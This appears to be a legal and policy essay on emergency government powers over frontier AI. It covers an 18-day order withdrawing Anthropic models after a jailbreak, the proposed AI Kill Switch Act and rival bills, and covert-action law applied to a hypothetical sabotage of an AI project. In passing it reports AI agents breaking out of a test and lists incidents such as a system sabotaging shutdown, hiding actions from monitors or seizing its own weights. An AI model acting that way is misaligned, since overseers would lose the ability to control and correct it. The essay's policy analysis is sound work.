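David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model, which would make the letter a last resort. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, later compared the most advanced models to "digital nuclear weapons". If a hostile intelligence service could have got Mythos's abilities out of Fable, a delay of a few days might have mattered a great deal, and publishing the reasons could have helped attackers.

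Anthropic denies that the jailbreak exposed any of those abilities. It says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. If so, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers, who could have used other models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted Fable back on sale, but the government has not published the assessment that Kessler mentioned. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

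The order also did not match the danger very well. It did not cover American criminals, who could use a jailbreak as effectively as foreign ones, and some of the foreign employees it covered might have been the people best able to fix the problem.

Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which made it look as though officials had singled out Anthropic. Officials had become more consistent by 26 June, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers and let the government vet each one.

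### Notice, reasons and a way to appeal

Some notice was possible in June. Anthropic and the government had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, so officials already knew whom to contact. If Sacks is right, they did warn the company informally. But the formal order gave Anthropic no time to prepare, and its customers learned of it when the models stopped working.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic says the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials described the evidence only verbally. Just Security suggested that the department issue public guidance on the threat and on what a company must do to remove it. Such guidance would also have helped other developers, who could not know whether their own models would be subject to similar orders.

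No other agency had to agree. Kessler told the House committee that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications but not necessarily these letters. Skipping their review saves time, but the departments might have asked why a rule about military intelligence was used to cut off a Canadian student.

Going to court would have been difficult because the 2018 export-control statute exempts the department's decisions from the general law under which courts review federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the department that had taken them away, so it was in a poor position to refuse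 conditions.

The restriction lasted only 18 days, which is short for an emergency measure and counts in the government's favour. But it ended only because the Commerce Department chose to lift it, and the department "reserves the right to reevaluate", as Lau and her co-authors report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute required the government's approval. An executive order of 2 June had only invited companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next company declined, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit their models. Gross warned that emergency powers tend to spread into ordinary law,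 and this one began to spread within five weeks.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

According to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complained that the Commerce Department had needed to use an export law "awkwardly". On 23 July, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security its own emergency power.

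According to Anadolu Agency, the bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million and the company that offers it to outside users earns at least $500 million a year from it. These thresholds exclude universities and small firms. They would also exclude a laboratory that spent billions on a secret model and sold nothing, even though that model could be more dangerous than a popular chatbot.

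The Homeland Security secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents would include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour that caused ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also qualify.

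The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The secretary might first tell the company to restrict some users, reduce the system's computing power or disable a single ability, and order a full shutdown only if those steps were not enough. The company would carry out the order itself and keep the weights and records, so investigators could later check whether the danger had been real. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) also lists moving services to a backup as a possible measure and refers to the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

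A company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours and could later appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington. It would have to obey in the meantime or face the fine of up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. Other breaches of the bill would carry fines of up to $2 million a day.

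The bill is much better than the June order on almost every point. But it would probably not have applied in June, because the incidents it lists mostly involve a model acting against its developer's intentions, and a person who tricks a model into finding software flaws is misusing it. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have been covered either. Broadband Breakfast notes that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and one of the models was unreleased.

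The Commerce Department would presumably also keep its export powers, since the bill amends the Homeland Security Act. An administration that could not meet the new conditions could send another letter. Congress could try to prevent this by making the Act the only lawful way to order an AI system shut down. In 1978, it similarly made the new surveillance statute the only lawful way to wiretap suspected spies inside the country. President George W. Bush still authorised wiretaps outside that statute after September 11, but because of the exclusivity clause, his critics could accuse him of breaking a clear rule.

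### Objections to a government switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power than to use it to stop an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he also argues that companies would treat the legal minimum as good enough and stop competing on safety. American developers, he argues, would fall behind Chinese ones that the law cannot reach. He also sees a threat to free speech, because a language model is a communications technology. Similar fears helped to defeat an "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010.

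The June order supports Thierer's worry about misuse, but it is weak evidence against the bill. The government already had the power to switch off a model, and used it without having to name an incident or choose the mildest step that would work. Rejecting the bill would leave that power in place. The worry about a low legal minimum is more persuasive, although a company can hardly compete on its ability to shut down a system if it has never built that ability.

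*Reason* also suggests that the bill is a hasty reaction to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. But the published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before that disclosure, so most of the work on the bill must have come earlier.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the discussion is premature. He told NBC News that AI systems do not yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He is right that OpenAI was able to stop its agents. But a company has to build the controls before it needs them, and monitoring doesn't help much if nobody has the authority to act on the results.

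### The Cato Institute's limits

The bill would regulate one federal department, whereas the Cato Institute's essay, published in October 2026, is mainly about state governors. Many state emergency laws are old and were written with floods and enemy attacks in mind. They let a governor suspend regulations or take private property after any "man-made" disaster. A frightened public might encourage governors to use these powers. In a poll that Cato cites, 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity.

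Cato's main evidence for acting early comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's governor relied on a 1945 law that let her extend an emergency indefinitely, until the state's Supreme Court struck down the law. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. By then people were judging the rules by their opinions of the governor and the lockdowns, which made the reforms more partisan than necessary.

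The table sets the limits that Cato proposes against the June order and the reported terms of Lieu's bill:

| Limit proposed by Cato | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Objective findings that outsiders have examined | Unpublished government assessment | Secretary determines that a listed incident has occurred |
| Lapses unless the legislature approves it, for example within 14 days | No vote | None reported |
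| Fixed end date, with fresh evidence for each renewal | None announced | None reported |
| Only specified powers | Covered every foreign national | Listed measures, in proportion to the danger |

Lieu's bill does well on the last limit and fairly well on the first. Its main weakness is that, on the reported terms, nothing would make an order lapse if the company challenging it in court lost or gave up.

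A 14-day limit would have ended the June order on 26 June unless Congress had approved it. To get that approval, officials would have had to show legislators some evidence, in secret if necessary. Ackerman's rising majorities apply the same idea to emergencies that last for months. But two weeks is long enough to put great pressure on a company. A government that mainly wanted concessions might get them before any vote, so the court appeal would still matter.

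### Banning the technology by ordinary law

Congress could also act without waiting for an emergency. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After that, companies would need approval before deploying an advanced system. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forced to dissolve.

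This is harsher than anything in Lieu's bill, but it has some virtues the June order lacked. Legislators would debate the ban in public, it would apply to every company, and developers would know about it before they built anything. The problem is the definition of the banned systems. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a summary of the bill says it covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor might argue that some existing models already do.

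A milder bill from the Republican senator John Kennedy would have required developers to install an emergency switch and left them to decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul thought the requirement too open-ended and wondered whether doctors would need one for software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay.

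None of these bills had become law by the end of November. Lieu wanted a vote on his bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January, when any bill that has not passed will have to start again. The sponsor of the FRONTIER Act had hoped for a hearing in November and a possible vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The November elections improved the prospects of all these bills in Congress. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House Democrats then elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. But President Trump had threatened before the elections to veto Democratic legislation, and in September he told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of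 the votes in each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lieu's bill has a Republican co-sponsor and might attract more Republican support, but the Sanders ban almost certainly would not.

### Rules for an incident and rules for a forecast

The evidence for writing emergency rules early is limited, because the June order is only one case and nobody has yet used a statute like Lieu's. It does suggest that a government without a suitable law will stretch an existing one beyond its purpose, and that rules written early can fail to cover the next emergency. A bill drafted in July would probably not have covered either of that summer's two best-known incidents.

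The bills also differ on when officials could act, which matters for the eight-week case. Lieu's bill would allow action only after an incident, which makes the power harder to abuse but useless when a danger has only been forecast. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which could include a forecast but gives officials much more room to exaggerate. A legislature could combine the two approaches by allowing only mild, temporary steps in response to a forecast, and a full shutdown only after an incident or an independent finding.

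If the host state had such a law, the government that received the warning could ask the host to disable one dangerous ability for two weeks while inspectors looked at the evidence. The host could agree without admitting that its company was about to cause a catastrophe, and would find a refusal harder to explain.

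## Whether covert action can be held to account

If the host state refuses every request, the government that received the warning may decide to act in secret. The United States has regulated such decisions by statute since 1974, largely because earlier presidents left little record of what they had ordered.

### From deniability to signed findings

For nearly three decades after Congress created the CIA in 1947, hardly anyone outside the executive checked its operations. DeVine notes that no statute required President Dwight Eisenhower to tell Congress when he had the agency organise the overthrow of Iran's elected government in 1953. Some legislators preferred not to know. In *An Overt Turn on Covert Action*, Radsan (2009) quotes Senator John Stennis telling a CIA officer who offered to brief him, "No, no, my boy, don't tell me." Presidents often approved operations only by implication,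 so their subordinates took the blame when something went wrong, a system officials called plausible deniability.

The Vietnam War, Watergate and disclosures about CIA operations abroad weakened Congress's trust in presidents. In December 1974 the Hughes-Ryan Amendment cut off money for CIA operations abroad, other than intelligence gathering, unless the President found each one important to national security and reported it to Congress "in a timely fashion". The finding did not have to be in writing, and presidents could argue that a report was timely even after the operation had ended, when, as Radsan points out, Congress could no longer cut off its funding.

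In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. It found at least eight CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro but could not establish whether any president had ordered them. Deniability was meant to keep that hidden. The committee wrote in its final report that it had seriously considered proposing a total ban on covert action. Instead it recommended reserving covert action for grave and unforeseen threats that open methods could not meet, and telling the oversight committees beforehand. A government that had heard warnings about AI for years would have difficulty calling a threat from AI unforeseen.

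The Senate and the House then set up permanent intelligence committees. A 1980 law made these two committees the main recipients of reports, which had previously gone to as many as eight committees. The law also made clear that the President did not need the two committees' approval.

The Reagan administration soon tested this arrangement. It secretly sold missiles to Iran to try to free American hostages in Lebanon, and diverted some of the profits to the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels whose funding Congress had restricted. In December 1985 Reagan signed a finding meant to approve a shipment the CIA had helped with the month before. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed the finding. A second finding, in January 1986, told the CIA to keep the sales from Congress. The committees heard nothing for ten months, until a Lebanese magazine exposed the sales, and the administration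 maintained that notice after such a delay was still "timely".

The congressional inquiry into the Iran-Contra affair blamed officials for ignoring the law, not the law itself. Congress tightened the law anyway in 1991. It wanted a firm 48-hour deadline for telling the committees, but President George H. W. Bush resisted and the final version has none.

### What the statute requires

The U.S. Code now sets out these steps for a covert action:

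1. The President personally makes a written finding, within 48 hours of his decision if there is no time to write one first.
2. The finding names each agency that will play a significant part and discloses any planned use of outsiders, such as a foreign intelligence service.
3. The finding cannot approve something that has already happened, or authorise a breach of the Constitution or a federal statute.
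4. No agency may spend money on the operation until the President has issued the finding.
5. The President reports the finding in writing to the two intelligence committees before the operation begins.
6. He also reports significant changes and significant new steps. In deciding whether a step is significant, he must consider whether it puts lives at risk or could seriously damage relations with another country.

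A president who has signed a finding cannot later deny knowing about the operation. Chesney (2013), in *Computer Network Operations and U.S. Domestic Law*, adds that several departments usually help prepare a finding, which gives officials with different priorities a chance to object.

Two exceptions weaken the fifth step. The first applies in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", when the President may show the finding to only eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. He must give written reasons, and the other committee members receive only a general description. After 180 days he must either open the finding to both committees or state again that the secrecy is essential, and he can keep restating it. The second exception lets him give no advance notice if he explains why and informs the committees "in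 a timely fashion", a phrase still in the law despite the trouble it caused in 1986.

When only a few legislators are told about a covert programme, it is hard for them to do anything about it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few told about a secret surveillance programme, wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate it because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff. The CIA's interrogation programme is a worse example. According to the Senate's own study, the leaders of its intelligence committee first heard about the harsh methods in September 2002, after interrogators had begun using them. The other members were not told until September 2006, shortly before President George W. Bush announced the programme on television.

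### The military route

The statute does not apply to "traditional military activities". Chesney argues that Congress and the first Bush administration agreed that an operation qualifies if the armed forces command and carry it out and fighting is under way or anticipated, whether or not armies have done similar things in the past. Fighting counts as anticipated once the President or the Defense Secretary has authorised planning for it. This test appears only in committee reports, so officials can dispute it.

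The US military presumably has plans for a war with any major rival, so the second condition is easy to meet. Chesney thinks the Stuxnet attack on Iran could have qualified if the military had run it. He cites the journalist David Sanger's account that Defense Secretary Robert Gates insisted on moving the operation to the intelligence agencies. President Barack Obama then had to renew findings for it, so the choice of agency determined which rules applied.

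In 2018 Congress let more cyber operations take the military route. DeVine explains that secret military operations in cyberspace now count as traditional military activities even where there is no fighting. Legislators complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" debating the question, and that the military could operate secretly everywhere except in cyberspace. The Defense Secretary must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours of the more sensitive operations, but the intelligence committees, which have more experience judging spies' reports, might not be told at all.

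The House intelligence committee had complained about this kind of relabelling in 2009, when it said the Pentagon was describing secret intelligence work as preparation for military operations that might never take place. In the eight-week case, officials could treat a cyberattack on the company as a military operation if they connected it to a defence plan or to deterrence. Congress wrote the law with hostile states and hackers in mind, but the government's lawyers could interpret it broadly.

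### Findings and international law

The limits on what a finding can authorise don't mention international law. Chesney found nothing in the text or its history to suggest that Congress meant to give presidents standing permission to violate it. Some lawyers for the executive interpret the omission differently.

*Requiem for a Heavyweight*, a 2024 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, quotes two nominees for CIA general counsel. Courtney Elwood, President Trump's nominee, wrote in 2017 that Congress had not prohibited covert action that violates customary international law or a non-self-executing treaty, meaning one that American courts cannot enforce until Congress passes a statute. Kate Heinzelman, President Biden's nominee, took much the same view in 2022. Most American lawyers consider the UN Charter non-self-executing, so on this reading a President could, without breaking American law,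 sign a finding authorizing an operation that violates the Charter's ban on force.

Government lawyers have sometimes been more cautious. According to a press report Chesney cites, the Justice Department drafted an opinion in 2010 that required cyber operations outside war zones to have the consent of any country whose servers they might affect. It is unclear whether the draft covered covert action.

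An American court is unlikely to settle the question. The *Harvard* note concludes that judges would probably uphold the covert action statute even if they became stricter about how much power Congress may give presidents, because they treat intelligence as largely a matter for the President. The people with the best reason to sue would also usually not know whom to sue.

### Ministerial authorisation in Britain

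In Britain, a Secretary of State, usually the Foreign Secretary, can authorise the intelligence services to do something abroad that would otherwise break British law. An officer who acts under this authorisation is free of criminal and civil liability in Britain. The power comes from section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which newspapers call the "James Bond clause".

The minister must be satisfied that the act is necessary for the agency's work and that its nature and likely consequences will be reasonable. An authorisation lasts six months, and the minister can renew it. The section does not explicitly permit or exclude killing.

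The main difference between a section 7 authorisation and an American finding is that the authorisation removes liability under British law, whereas a finding lets an operation go ahead but cannot override a federal statute. Parliament also learns less beforehand than Congress does, because no committee has to be told of an operation before it starts. The Intelligence and Security Committee can normally examine an operation only when it is over. A senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, reviews authorisations after ministers have signed them. In the eight-week case, a British minister could therefore approve the sabotage without any outsider knowing until afterwards.

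The British system also depends on officials asking for a signature. In 2004 British intelligence helped the CIA deliver a Libyan dissident, Abdel Hakim Belhaj, and his pregnant wife, Fatima Boudchar, to Muammar Gaddafi's government. Prosecutors decided in 2016 not to charge the senior officer involved. They said he had sought political authority for some of his actions, but not through a formal written process. In 2018, after the Foreign Secretary of 2004 had left Parliament, the Prime Minister apologised to the couple and the government paid Boudchar £500,000.

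### The eight-week case under the existing rules

The table shows who would approve the sabotage and which outsiders would learn of it under each set of rules:

| Route | Who approves | Who hears outside the executive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action, ordinary notice | President | Both intelligence committees | Before it starts |
| Covert action, limited notice | President | Eight congressional leaders | Before it starts |
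| Covert action, no advance notice | President | Both intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion" |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | President or Defense Secretary | Defence committees | Within 48 hours |
| British section 7 | Secretary of State | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | At a later review |

Suppose the government is American and the President chooses limited notice. Eight legislators then read his finding that the operation is necessary and important. The statute does not require the finding to state how likely the catastrophe is, how many of the forty people might die or what else the government has tried. The eight can ask, but probably none of them could judge the answers about an AI system.

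They could not veto the operation either. Congress can refuse money for a campaign that lasts for years, as it did with the Contras, but it could hardly pass a law against one night's sabotage without revealing the plan. A legislator's most powerful option is to make the plan public. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings, and Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read from the secret Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. A senator who revealed the sabotage plan this way would stop it, but would also warn the company and perhaps expose the source inside it. Most of the realistic opposition would therefore come from executive branch officials who argue against the finding or threaten to resign.

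Punishment at home is even less likely. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that former presidents have absolute immunity for acts within their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. The officers who carried out the sabotage have no such immunity, but the President can pardon them. The ban on violating federal statutes also depends on how the executive's own lawyers interpret them. In 2010 they advised that laws against murdering people abroad did not forbid the planned killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al-Qaeda, because officials would be acting with public authority.

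The saboteurs would be in more danger from the host state's police. French agents bombed the *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in July 1985, killing a photographer, Fernando Pereira. New Zealand's police caught two of the agents, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year sentences. France negotiated their transfer to a French island in the Pacific. Both were back in France by May 1988, and the officials who ordered the bombing never stood trial.

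### Proposals for AI

Most proposals that could fill these gaps come from related debates. The clearest exception is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in 2025 by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. If there were credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence, its article on "protective actions" would let a member state take necessary and proportionate action as a last resort, including cyber sabotage and military strikes, even against a state outside the treaty.

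The treaty would require the acting state to publish a statement explaining the purpose of the action and when it would end, either when the action began or as soon as security permitted. The sabotage would then be open, or secret only for a while, which would make it much easier to judge. However, the treaty would not bind a host state that never joined, and a government could interpret "as soon as security permits" as loosely as Reagan's lawyers interpreted "timely".

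Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the opposite danger, that other countries will attack the United States because they fear what it might do with powerful AI. They suggest stricter oversight of covert action as one way for the United States to promise credibly that it won't threaten its rivals' survival. Congress could replace "timely fashion" with a fixed period, end the President's power to renew limited notice after 180 days, and inform the armed services and foreign affairs committees when an operation might amount to a use of force. Patell and Guest mistake the existing 48-hour limit for a deadline for telling Congress, but it only limits how long officials have to write up the finding. Their changes would still suit sabotage of AI projects well, and the third would partly close the gap between the covert and military routes.

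Patell and Guest also want Congress to have more say over military first strikes. They warn that one recent bill defined a significant conflict as combat that lasts, or that the President expects to last, more than a week. A raid on an AI facility would be over well within a week. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and without that pressure, informing more legislators might change little.

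In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, examines governments' own use of AI. She argues that when a secretive agency relies on a system whose reasoning is hard to follow, outsiders face two layers of obscurity. She has suggested regulating the riskiest uses somewhat as American law regulates covert action, with approval at the highest level and reports to Congress. The problem she describes could easily arise in the eight-week case, although her proposal isn't about sabotage. If the intelligence service had used an AI system to analyse the stolen test results, legislators would have to judge a secret forecast that one AI system had made about another.

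Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends drafting agreements before an AI crisis that settle the main obligations and leave other parts for governments to adapt. It cites an amendment phasing out certain refrigerants that diplomats drafted years before states adopted it in 2016. Governments would also agree on red lines in advance and give themselves emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions and remain subject to the courts. These proposals don't address covert action, but a ready-made agreement on inspections would still be useful because the government could offer it to the host in the first week. However, Chatham House acknowledges that using such a draft depends on political will at the time, and the host government in the eight-week case thinks there is no crisis.

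### A panel of technical sceptics

Before the President signs a finding against an AI project, a small panel of engineers could be assigned to argue that the danger is not real. He could overrule them only in writing, and their objections would go to Congress with the finding. This would give legislators like Rockefeller the technical advice they lack.

Something similar happened before the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, which DeVine counts as a covert action. A few analysts who had not worked on the case reviewed the evidence that he was living in a compound in Pakistan. They were less confident than the CIA's own team, with estimates as low as 40 per cent. Obama approved the raid knowing how uncertain the evidence was, and the review did not leak.

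The best objection is that a suitable panel would be hard to find. Every additional member increases the risk of a leak, and many of the engineers who understand the most advanced systems work for the target's competitors, which would profit from the sabotage. Experts from government AI safety institutes would have less of a conflict of interest, and Chatham House already wants these institutes to act as trusted technical authorities in a crisis. Delay is a smaller problem, since ten days' work would still leave more than six weeks.

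Outsiders are not always sceptical, either. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, many of them hawks, reassess its evidence on Soviet forces. They reached more alarming conclusions than the agency had, and many of these turned out to be wrong. Leaders of the opposition party might therefore be better placed than the President to choose the members of an outside panel.

### A fixed date for disclosure

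A law could require a sealed record of the order and set the date for publishing it. The existing statute helps a little. Under it, the chairman of each intelligence committee must receive a signed copy of the finding, so an official could no longer get rid of the evidence by destroying one document.

The strongest argument against a fixed date for disclosure is that disclosure could start another crisis, at a time everyone knows in advance. The host government might have chosen to play down the attack, as Syria's president was able to do when Israel kept quiet about its strike in 2007. An official admission would put pressure on the host to retaliate. It could also expose the engineer who gave the warning, if the engineer still lived there.

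A court could allow a postponement for reasons like these, but one postponement tends to lead to more. In 1989 the State Department published a history of American policy towards Iran in the early 1950s that left out the CIA's part in the 1953 coup. Historians protested, and in 1991 Congress required the department to publish such records within 30 years of the events. The corrected volume on Iran appeared in 2017, 64 years after the coup. Limiting the court to one postponement of at most a year would give the engineer time to leave and prevent the government from delaying until everyone responsible had died.

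### Compensation without a confession

Victims of secret operations rarely win compensation in the courts of the state that harmed them. In 2003 Macedonian police seized Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, and handed him to the CIA, which held him in Afghanistan for months because it had mistaken him for somebody else. American courts dismissed his lawsuit, ruling that a trial would reveal state secrets. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Macedonia to pay him €60,000, but the court had no jurisdiction over the United States.

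An international fund could get round the secrecy by paying the families of anyone killed by sabotage at an AI site, without establishing who was responsible. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could deposit assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke a promise of restraint. Governments with large AI industries or capable intelligence services could pay into a compensation fund on a similar principle. The family of a guard killed in such an attack would receive money within months, without having to prove a case against a foreign government.

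The objection is that such a fund would make sabotage cheaper, because innocent governments would pay most of the cost, and that the guilty government could tell itself it had looked after the victims. The fund would therefore need the right to recover the whole amount, with a penalty, from any state later shown to be responsible. It would also have to distinguish sabotage from an ordinary fire, which is difficult when the saboteurs have tried to make it look like an accident.

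### An inquiry afterwards

An inquiry is of little use if the government under suspicion controls it. After the *Rainbow Warrior* bombing, the French government asked a senior official, Bernard Tricot, to investigate, and in August 1985 he reported that he had found no reason to believe France had ordered it. Within a month, newspaper reports had forced the defence minister to resign and the Prime Minister to admit that French agents had sunk the ship. A legislature could prevent such control by making an inquiry automatic after any covert action that kills someone, and by choosing its members before anyone knows which operation they will examine.

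Even an independent inquiry can make punishment harder. Congress wanted the truth about Iran-Contra quickly, so it gave Poindexter and his aide Oliver North limited immunity in return for their testimony. Juries later convicted both men, but appeals courts overturned the convictions because that testimony might have influenced witnesses at their trials. The independent prosecutor worked for more than six years. In December 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other officials, two of whom were still awaiting trial.

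A legislature that sets up an inquiry should therefore decide in advance whether prosecutors or investigators go first. After an attack on an AI company, there is a good case for starting with the investigators, because other governments will want to know whether the danger was real before they consider an attack of their own, and they may not wait six years for a trial.
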